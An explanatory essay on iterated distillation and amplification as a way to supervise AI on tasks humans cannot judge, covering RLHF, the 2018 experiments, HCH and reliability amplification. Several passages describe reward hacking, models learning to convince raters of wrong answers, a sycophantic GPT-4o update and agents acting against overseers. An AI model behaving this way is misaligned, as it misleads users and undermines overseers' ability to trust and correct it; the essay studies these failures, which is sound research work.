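# Iterated distillation and amplification, and whether AI-assisted human feedback should already be used to train frontier models

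## Why is human feedback not enough to train models on hard tasks?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well on their own. A person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, developers train a new model on what the team produces, and the cycle repeats with copies of the new model.

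The nearest practical form of IDA is a modified version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI developers already use widely. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. In the modified version, an AI system points out possible flaws or gathers evidence before the person decides. If that help is inexpensive and improves the ratings, one would expect developers of frontier models (the most capable models of the day) to be using it already, though whether they should is a separate question. Both questions arise because ordinary RLHF has a weakness when a task is too hard for the rater to judge.

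### How developers train a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model's parameters so that, at each point in a very large body of text, the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss for a text is the sum, over its tokens, of minus the log of the probability the model gave to each one (Patel, 2025, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, including some data from later stages of training.

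Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

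Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to behave like an assistant. It uses the same loss as pretraining, but the data is a much smaller, curated set of prompts with good answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update, describes the company's set as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. SFT is therefore limited to tasks for which someone can write a good answer.

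Reinforcement learning relaxes that requirement. The model, which in this context goes by the name "policy", writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from three main sources:

- In RLHF, people compare answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and does the scoring.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the comparing in place of the people. The method costs far less, and any bias in the AI judge passes into the training signal.
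- In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for instance by matching a final number or running tests on a piece of code.

Developers mix these sources, in proportions that have changed over time. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, then added a small RLVR stage of roughly 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 relied mainly on RLVR and used preference-based reward models only in the last round. In several of the newest recipes, developers train separate specialist models with heavy reinforcement learning and then combine their skills in one model. Kimi K3 combines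 nine specialists this way.

These are mostly open models. The companies behind the leading closed models have not released full details, but OpenAI confirms in its GPT-5.5 system card that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they answer.

### RLHF on one pair of answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a pair of answers from PRISM as an example. PRISM is a dataset of human judgments on model outputs from 1,500 participants in 75 countries. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers GPT-4's answer.

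That preference is one data point for the reward model. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, the score r. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss for one comparison is then

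loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Some invented scores for the two answers about South Africa show how it behaves (logs are natural):

| Score, "Ramaphosa" (preferred) | Score, "Zuma" (rejected) | Difference | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.13 |

Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the answer the rater chose relative to the score of the other answer. The adjustment is large when the rejected answer scores higher, and it shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above it. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both would not change it.

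After many thousands of such comparisons, the developer uses the reward model to train the policy. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimization algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point. What training maximizes is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the fine-tuned model, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers add this penalty because they expect the reward model to be wrong in places.

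### When the rater misses the error

Suppose the rater remembers Zuma as president, finds the caveats in the other answer tiresome and picks the first one. With the scores in the last row of the table, the loss on this comparison is 2.13 instead of 0.13, and training raises the wrong answer's score. Who governs South Africa affects the loss only through the rater's choice. A quick search would fix this mistake, but the rater may have no way to find a gap in the middle of a long proof, or a subtle security hole in a large program, in the time available.

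A reward model trained on human comparisons can still rank answers correctly when some raters are careless, but not when most raters prefer a flawed answer because they cannot see the flaw. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, the training loss is lowest when the model scores A higher than B by log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose raters can see which of two answers is sound, but 30 percent of them click carelessly and choose the other. The sound answer then scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the carelessness narrows the gap without changing the order. If raters cannot see the flaw and 60 percent prefer the flawed answer because it reads better, the flawed answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Hiring more raters of the same kind would make the estimate of that gap more precise without reversing it.

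Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but is biased. That is plausible for chat, where what raters like is close to what the developer wants. But on tasks where raters share a blind spot, human data is biased too.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bias, so a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the model. Liu and colleagues give the known solution for the penalized objective above, in which the best policy assigns each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). If β = 0.1 and the two answers are the only ones possible, a model that began by giving each of them half the time would end up giving the flawed one 98 percent of the time. If it began by giving the flawed answer 10 percent of the time, it would still end at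 about 86 percent. Real training has countless possible answers and usually stops short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size.

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the training signal instead of doing the task well. Liu and colleagues define it as optimizing for answers that score highly under the learned reward without a matching gain in true utility, which nobody observes directly. Common symptoms are padded, repetitive or stylistically overdone answers. There is also experimental evidence that training on human ratings can make a model better at convincing raters that its wrong answers are right.

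Reward and utility can diverge for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the reward model may predict its raters' judgments poorly. Patel describes a deliberately exaggerated case in which a reward model is trained only on comparisons between good answers that differ in formatting. It learns to score formatting, and later gives high scores to well-formatted nonsense that any rater would have rejected. Collecting fresh comparisons on the policy's current outputs would help, as would averaging several reward models to limit the effect of any one model's errors, or increasing the KL penalty.

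The second fault is in the ratings, and those measures do little to correct it. Several reward models trained on the same mistaken judgments will tend to make the same mistake. A heavier penalty slows the policy's drift toward the flawed answer, but it also slows every other improvement.

The usual tests don't reliably expose bad ratings. Lambert reproduces an experiment from Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against the first model and tracked its score on the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This test is good at detecting when a policy exploits flaws specific to one reward model. But both halves came from the same pool of human judgments, so an error that most of the raters missed would raise both scores.

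### Tasks without a training signal

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that turned IDA into a working experiment, sort machine-learning problems by where the training signal can come from. An algorithmic signal exists when a program can check the result or generate correct examples. A human signal exists when people can demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Beyond these lie tasks for which neither is available. Their examples, for supervised learning and for reinforcement learning, are these:

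| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

Setting economic policy, doing research at the scientific frontier and securing a large computer network also belong in the last column. A single person cannot do these tasks well or understand enough of the situation to judge an AI system's attempts. Results sometimes show how well a task was done, as several years of growth figures might after a change in economic policy, but they arrive far too slowly to use for training.

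Christiano and colleagues observe that developers in such cases tend to fall back on a short-term proxy. Their example is user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and correlates with long-term benefit to society until an optimized system learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

A milder but related problem arose at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Offline evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began rolling it back within days. This evidence is only suggestive, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI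 says only that the clicks "likely" amplified the effect. Users could not easily judge, when they clicked, whether an answer was good for them, though the task was not hard in the way a long proof is.

Since 2018, RLVR has moved much of mathematics and programming into the first column, including problems that most human raters could not grade. A task can be very hard for people and still have an excellent training signal if a program can check the result. But programs can often check only narrow properties. Liu and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards do not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone, so they treat RLVR as a complement to RLHF. A single piece of software can fall into all three columns. A test suite shows whether it runs correctly on the cases tested, a reviewer can say whether it is readable, and possibly nobody can say with confidence whether a change across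 hundreds of files has introduced a security vulnerability.

RLAIF does not solve this problem either. An AI judge may well catch errors that people miss, but developers need a reason to trust its judgments on tasks that people cannot check. Christiano and colleagues propose creating a training signal for these tasks by breaking them down, with AI assistance, into simpler ones that a person or a program can already judge.

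## How does iterated distillation and amplification work?

IDA can produce a training signal for a hard task only if people can break the task into simpler ones and do the smallest pieces themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the 2018 paper, gives the example of defending a large computer network. A person can split this task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. But the whole task involves more subtasks than any person could work through. In IDA, copies of a model do most of them, and the model learns to do so in stages, starting with pieces small enough for a person to handle alone.

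### The amplified system

Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. In the amplification step, H and several copies of X work together on a question, forming the amplified system, Amplifyᴴ(X). In the distillation step, developers train X to give the system's answers directly, without H or the other copies.

If distillation goes well, the new X is nearly as good as the team it learned from and as fast as a single model. At the start, X may answer at random, so H does all the work and X learns what H can do unaided. Later, H mostly coordinates.

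To turn this outline into a training procedure, developers have to decide which tasks X learns, how H and X work together, and how X learns from the result.

The tasks have to include everything that H might delegate. A model that helps compare two transit system designs may have to estimate the interest rate on the city's debt, so training it only on transit comparisons would leave it of little use. Christiano and colleagues chose question answering, a format that suits almost any part of a larger problem.

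Amplification here works by delegation. H poses a subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H reads the answer before choosing the next subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes the final answer. In the transit example, H might ask about construction costs, likely usage and the risks of each design, and could have each of these questions divided further. H also has to decide how much each consideration matters, for instance how much disruption during construction a shorter journey is worth. These value judgments shape the answers X learns from, and the hope is that X learns both what H wants and how to achieve it.

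Finally, X is trained by supervised learning on pairs of questions and final answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications will instead need a reward learned from the amplified system. This version is the closest to AI-assisted human feedback.

### Applying a permutation 64 times

One of the paper's test tasks is simple enough to follow through every round. A permutation σ rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64, sending each number to a place of its own. Write σ(x) for the place where x lands after one application and σᵏ(x) for the place where it lands after k. The task is to find σᵏ(x) for large k, and H's only skill is a rule for cutting k in half:

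σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

H never sees the whole permutation. It can look up the correct value of a single application, σ(x), directly in the permutation, but it has to query X for anything that takes more than one application.

Suppose σ sends 1 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8 and 8 to 2, and the question is σ⁴(1). H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 3, then asks for σ²(3) and gets 2, which is the answer. For σ⁵(1), H would take the same two steps and then look up σ(2).

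It takes six doublings to get from a single look-up to k = 64. The last column shows how many people would be needed to get the same answer if nobody trained a model to replace them. Each person would apply H's rule to one question.

| Round | Question | What H does | What X has learned afterwards | People needed without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ²(x) | Looks up σ(x), then σ of the result | Powers 2 and 3 | 1 |
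| 2 | σ⁴(x) | Asks X for σ²(x), then σ² of the result | Powers 4 to 7 | 3 |
| 3 | σ⁸(x) | Asks X for σ⁴(x), then σ⁴ of the result | Powers 8 to 15 | 7 |
| 4 | σ¹⁶(x) | Asks X for σ⁸(x), then σ⁸ of the result | Powers 16 to 31 | 15 |
| 5 | σ³²(x) | Asks X for σ¹⁶(x), then σ¹⁶ of the result | Powers 32 to 63 | 31 |
| 6 | σ⁶⁴(x) | Asks X for σ³²(x), then σ³² of the result | Power 64 | 63 |

H's work stays the same from the second round on, at two questions to X and sometimes one look-up. The number of people that X stands in for roughly doubles each time. (The paper's main text has k running up to 64, but its appendix has k below 64, so the sixth round goes one doubling past the training that the appendix describes.)

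The separate rounds are a simplification. In the experiment, a single X was trained on all the powers mixed together. It became accurate on squares and cubes first, because H could answer those without help. X could then learn each higher range of powers once it was reliable on the range below.

Errors also roughly double at each level, because an answer is right only if both answers from the level below are right. Christiano and colleagues found that the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down. If X got squares right 99 percent of the time, errors were independent and training added no more, X would get the 64th power, which takes 32 squarings, right only about 72 percent of the time. X therefore has to become almost perfect on the easy questions before the hard ones are worth training on.

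### How the 2018 implementation trained the model

Training X takes far more answers than a person could supply. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second model, H′, to imitate H. It learns only how H picks subquestions and combines the answers, which should take much less data than learning to do the whole task. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of X, and the system records the full transcript of each: the question, every subquestion and its answer, and the final answer.
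2. H′ learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, again with the help of X, answers many more questions. The system records each question with its final answer.
4. X learns to predict the final answer from the question.

Since the fourth process leaves out the subquestions, X can reach the answer in some other way. Christiano and colleagues want this freedom because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it also means that H's breakdown of a problem doesn't show how the finished model solves it.

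Training could easily be unstable, since X learns from a system that contains X. X's answers also change throughout training, so H′ keeps receiving sub-answers unlike those in the older transcripts and has to keep learning from new transcripts. The team therefore used a running average of X over about 1,000 training batches as the helper, instead of its latest version. In early experiments, this appeared to make training more stable without slowing it down materially.

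### Results on five algorithmic tasks

All five tasks have exact answers that a conventional program could compute. A short hand-written algorithm, rather than a person, served as H. The right-hand column shows how many times the team called this algorithm during training.

| Task | Question | How H breaks it down | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications? | Halve k | 7,000 |
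| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Find a point nearer to the label, and ask about that point | 20,000 |
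| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along a network of one-way links? | Find the first step, and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The shortest path task shows that a subquestion need not be smaller than the original. To find the first step from x toward y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, which is either another answer from X or a random neighbor of x. It checks that both candidates are neighbors of x and asks X for distances to see which is closer to y. Early in training, X's suggestions are worthless, so any progress comes from the random neighbors. As X learns from the closer candidates, its own suggestions improve. If the sub-answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, H returns a question mark instead of a guess.

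The experiments compared iterated amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which X trained on the true answers. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks and needed at worst modestly more training steps. Each question took about twice as much computation, because the system had to generate its own training answer by calling X and H′ between 3 and 10 times. The goal was to match supervised learning, since X received less information under iterated amplification. Apart from the elementary look-ups, it never saw true answers to the questions it was learning.

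Amplification required less expert effort than supervised learning, taking between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H rather than tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, but they argue that the advantage should persist because breaking a task down with X's help is easier than solving it without that help. That seems right for the permutations, where the rule fits on two lines. It is less obvious for a transit system, where knowing which questions to ask may be most of the expertise.

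These results show that the training loop can be stable and can build a complex skill from simple steps. As Christiano and colleagues state, the results provide no evidence that people can break down interesting real tasks, or that a model could learn the messy way people would do it. The team also began with a set of questions that already covered every subquestion H would ask. On a real task, the designers would have to construct such a set.

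The hand-written H is more reliable than a person would be. Its rules are correct, so correct answers to the subquestions lead to a correct overall answer, and its look-ups never fail. A person can ask the wrong subquestions or combine correct answers badly. OpenAI described the idea as in its very early stages and planned to use real people later.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration

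The same loop had already produced strong results in board games. Anthony, Tian and Barber named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The "expert" is a tree search, a program that looks ahead through possible continuations of a game, focusing mostly on the promising ones. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns to predict the expert's moves without looking ahead. The apprentice then guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to learn from.

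They measured one turn of this loop in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A network trained on the moves of a plain tree search learned to play about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network then won 97 percent of its games against the plain version. Guidance halved the search's speed, but doubling the plain version's search effort yielded a win rate of only 56 percent, so the gain came mainly from what the network had learned.

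AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2017, works on the same principle. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of who will win, v. Before each move, a tree search runs 1,600 simulations guided by these outputs and arrives at improved move probabilities, π. As Silver and Hassabis explain in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), the search relies on the network to evaluate positions and does not play out fast random games, as other Go programs did. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1. Training then lowers the loss

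(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The middle term is the distillation step, which brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search. The left term trains the network to predict the winner, and the right term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large.

Silver and colleagues also rated the final network with and without its search on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network played its top-ranked move and scored 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With search, it scored 5,185, well above every earlier version. Even after 40 days of training, the program depended on amplification for most of its strength.

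Christiano drew the parallel in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), where he called the program a proof of concept for a promising alignment strategy. In both systems a model learns to predict the outcome of an expensive process that calls the model many times. What the expensive process consists of, and where its standard of success comes from, is different:

| | Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero | IDA |
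|---|---|---|
| Fast model | Neural network that suggests moves | X |
| Amplification | Tree search guided by the network | H delegating to copies of X |
| Distillation | Network learns to predict the search's moves | X learns to predict the team's answers |
| Standard of success | Rules of the game | H's choice of subquestions and way of combining the answers |

A game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero gets reliable information from outside the loop from the start. IDA has no such score. Only H's decisions define a good answer, so a bad habit that enters the loop may stay there. In the discussion under his post, Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments. Their success is reassuring about stability,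 though the look-ups gave them some grounding.

Christiano nevertheless wants to do without an external score, because the tasks IDA is meant for lack a reliable one. A tree search optimizing for a simple goal in the real world would find whatever actions scored best, including harmful ones that the goal didn't rule out. He hoped that giving a well-intentioned system more time to think might instead make it both more capable and better aligned.

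### HCH, the ideal limit

AlphaGo Zero's training pushes the network toward a fixed point, where the search no longer changes the network's choice of moves. IDA also has a fixed point, called HCH, which Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* describes through a thought experiment. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they could consult the same machine. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

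HCH is a tree of people. The person at the top receives the question and passes subquestions to copies of themselves, who pass on subquestions of their own. The tree produces an answer only if the questions get easier on the way down. If everyone forwarded the question unchanged, no one would ever answer it. Finding σ⁶⁴(x) from the permutation table takes a small tree, with 63 people in six layers.

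Each round of IDA adds a layer to the tree that X imitates. After the first round, X imitates a person working alone. After the second, it imitates a person whose helpers are imitations of a person working alone, and so on. With perfect distillation and unlimited rounds, X would answer as HCH does. Letting H consult copies of X would then give the same answers as X alone, because HCH is itself a person consulting copies of HCH.

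This ideal splits the question of whether IDA is safe into two: whether HCH would give good answers, and whether a model trained by IDA would resemble HCH closely enough. On the first question, Christiano calls HCH the best precisely specified model he has of a person's "enlightened judgment", though a pretty problematic one. *Epistemology of HCH*, a later essay on how to interpret the idea, objects that nobody can specify HCH formally, because it depends on a human at almost every step. Both positions are reasonable, because the way the people connect is specified exactly, but what the tree can do depends on who they are and how they behave. For instance, an altruistic person might disregard the question and answer a more important one.

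*Humans consulting HCH* defines versions of the ideal that one could actually build. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would answer if they could consult HCHᴾ, which corresponds to distillation by supervised learning. Another version uses reinforcement learning to find the answers that a person with such help would score highest. Neither can be more capable than the learning algorithm inside it. Christiano did not know whether either could be as capable as that algorithm, but his intuition was that the reinforcement learning version probably could, and he was much less sure of the predictive one. He also saw a tension, since a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

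### The three conditions for safety

The case for IDA as a safety method is an argument by induction. In this argument, a model is aligned if it is trying to do what its overseer wants, and the current X is assumed to be aligned. If H and several copies of X form a team that is more capable than X and still aligned, and training on the team's answers yields a new X that is also aligned, then the next round starts with a better model that is still aligned. Repeating this step would lead to very capable models without producing an unsafe one along the way. Three conditions have to hold in every round.

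**The team outperforms the model.** Christiano and colleagues argue that the collaboration need not be efficient, because ten copies of X that do only 10 percent better than one still provide something to learn from. They point out that human organizations often accomplish far more than individuals can. They also expect copies of a model to be easier to coordinate than employees, because the copies have no office politics or conflicting interests and can work in sequence when a task can't be done in parallel. The analogy has a weakness, because people in an organization spend years building up shared knowledge, whereas each copy of X sees little more than its own subquestion. People disagree about whether hard problems can be divided this way.

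A small advantage also has to remain after distillation. Anthony and colleagues note that progress in expert iteration depends both on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and on how close the new apprentice gets to the expert. The same is true of IDA. If amplification raises some measure of performance by 10 percent and distillation then lowers it by 4 percent, performance rises 5.6 percent per round and doubles in about 13 rounds. If distillation lowers it by 10 percent, X ends each round slightly worse than it began.

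**Amplification preserves alignment.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and prominent critic of the proposal, doubted that many not-so-bright agents could add up to a powerful intelligence without in effect running an advanced AI program they did not understand. In an exchange on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Christiano replied that he thinks misalignment results from specific optimization pressures inside a system, and that he does not infer the safety of the whole from the safety of its parts. He wants to build weak agents free of such pressures, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing any, and repeat. Delegation is a candidate for combining them because H chooses every subquestion and decides what to do with every answer. But in a deep tree of subquestions, no single person sees how all the pieces fit together.

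The 2018 experiments could not test this condition, because a rule for halving an exponent involves no intentions to preserve, and the team could fail only by getting the answer wrong.

**Distillation preserves alignment.** X can learn to reproduce the team's answers on the training questions without acquiring the team's aims, and it might then behave quite differently on a question unlike any it trained on. As a safeguard, the overseer in IDA always includes a person and several copies of the current model, so it should be more capable than the model it is training and in a good position to notice problems. But it can only notice problems that show up in X's behavior or in what developers can learn about X's internal workings. In the discussion under *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader called safe distillation the hardest challenge of the whole approach and was referred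 to work on worst-case performance, which covers adversarial training (searching for inputs on which the model misbehaves and training on those), formal verification and tools for inspecting a model's internals. In another post from 2017, quoted in the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art reinforcement learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

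## Can the method scale to tasks that no person can judge?

IDA can scale to tasks that no person can judge only if, in every round, a person working with several copies of the current model does better than one copy alone. Errors must also not accumulate over the rounds, and the models' aims must not drift. Experiments with human volunteers give some evidence on whether people can divide hard problems among helpers. The debate about errors and aims rests mostly on argument, plus a mathematical proof about one kind of failure.

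### Splitting problems into self-contained pieces

The hope that people can divide up hard problems in this way is called the factored cognition hypothesis. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans loosely state it as the idea that people can solve complex cognitive tasks by repeatedly dividing them into easier, self-contained subtasks. Someone can solve a self-contained subtask without knowing what it is for. For example, a person working on part of a hard physics problem need not know that physics is involved. This is more demanding than ordinary teamwork, in which everyone usually knows the goal.

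Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment from late 2018, run with help from Ought, a research organization that studied the hypothesis using people in place of models. The 103 volunteers, all programmers, worked in relay on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each had ten minutes with a puzzle before passing their notes and code to someone new. One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The longest relay had 41 people and failed, probably in part because none of them found one wrong line of code.

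The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so one person could probably have solved many of the puzzles in the same time. But the work was spread unevenly, and Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone. They could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. One volunteer remembered opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. The same volunteer made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that required no understanding of the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

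A relay is also a poor model of IDA, because each player inherits all the unfinished work, whereas H keeps the question and sends out separate subquestions. A later experiment by Ought (2020) on judging arguments comes closer. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built a case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the case and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

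| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

People who saw only single steps could therefore catch most false claims, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones. Even these figures overstate how well the judges did, because Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, the accuracy in the bottom row falls to 59 percent. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that adding a layer of subclaims helped.

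One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The quotations included the words "kids" and "brats", which fit the claim, but the whole review makes clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, which no short quotation could convey. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. A person who sees only one step can check the evidence in front of them much more easily than they can notice that some is missing.

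The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks such results were predictable without an experiment, because companies divide up cognitive work every day and do it badly. When a business owner and a lawyer draft a contract, for example, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually produce a much better contract, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to solve this problem. Engineers have the same problem when the best way to fix a faulty laser is to use a different algorithm, because someone has to understand both parts well enough to see that. Ten engineers who constantly explain things to each other may manage it, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each probably would not.

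Some work divides well, as assembly lines show, but IDA needs almost every subtask to divide. A single subtask that does not divide could block everything that depends on it.

Copies of a model don't necessarily have conflicting interests as employees do, but Wentworth has seen serious coordination problems even in startups of about 20 people who basically shared a goal. That seems a fair reason to doubt that shared aims are enough, since it is hard to know what a colleague needs to be told even when everyone wants to help.

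The online forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* defends IDA on the grounds that Ought concentrated on pieces that someone could finish quickly, which IDA does not require. This is correct, since H could spend a month on a question and delegate large parts of it. The drawback is that developers can collect many training samples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what a person does in a month. Models may ease this problem, because they can read a ten-page document in seconds, and a model that already knows a subject can handle a much larger piece than a volunteer who is new to it. Ought's results are therefore better evidence against small pieces than against IDA. It is still unclear how large the pieces have to be, and some tasks may not be divisible at all.

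### How errors accumulate

The permutation example showed how small errors compound when every piece has to be right. If an answer depends on 64 look-ups and each independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the answer is right with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53 percent.

Repetition can fix this. If three copies do each look-up and the majority decides, a look-up goes wrong only when at least two copies fail:

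3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The whole answer is then right about 98 percent of the time, for three times the work. The copies have to vote at every look-up. If three copies each worked through all 64 look-ups alone and voted only at the end, the majority would be right just 54 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the three copies fail independently. If some failures affect all three at once, voting cannot remove them:

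| Share of failures common to all three copies | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One in ten | 92% |
| Half | 72% |
| All | 53% |

Copies of one model have the same parameters and training data, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Asking again helps correct random errors, but not a false belief that every copy learned in training.

In 2016 Christiano proposed a version of this voting, called reliability amplification, for failures more serious than a wrong look-up. He imagines an agent that nearly always means well but has a small probability ε of acting against its overseer. If any one agent can spoil a team's result, a team of ten fails about ten times as often as a single agent. To bring the rate back down, three agents discuss a decision and each proposes an action. All three then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the system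 picks at random from those with the most approval.

The probability that two or more of the three agents are bad is only about 3ε², which is tiny if ε is small. More often, exactly one is bad, with a probability of about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad agent's a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would still be ε. The procedure helps only if the good agents are better than chance at recognizing each other's proposals. Any such advantage reduces the failure rate, and repeating the procedure reduces it further.

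Ordinary error correction is easier because a calculation has one correct result, so all the working copies agree. Christiano points out that an open-ended decision may have many good answers. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good agents cannot agree on which good one to choose, voting may never bring the failure rate below 1 percent. A plan with several steps is harder still, since the agent that proposed the first step may be the only one that can continue it. The scheme also fails if the bad agent is much more capable than the other two and can persuade them to agree with it.

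Whether reliability improves from round to round depends on the starting failure rate. Suppose amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and voting then turns a rate p into about 3p² at best. A failure rate of 1 percent rises to 10 percent and then falls to about 3 percent, so the model ends the round worse than it began. A rate of 0.1 percent rises to 1 percent and then falls to 0.03 percent. Under these assumptions, reliability improves with every round if the starting rate is below about a third of a percent, and gets worse if it is above that. Distillation adds more mistakes, so the real threshold would be lower. Christiano wrote that if reliability amplification does not work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach.

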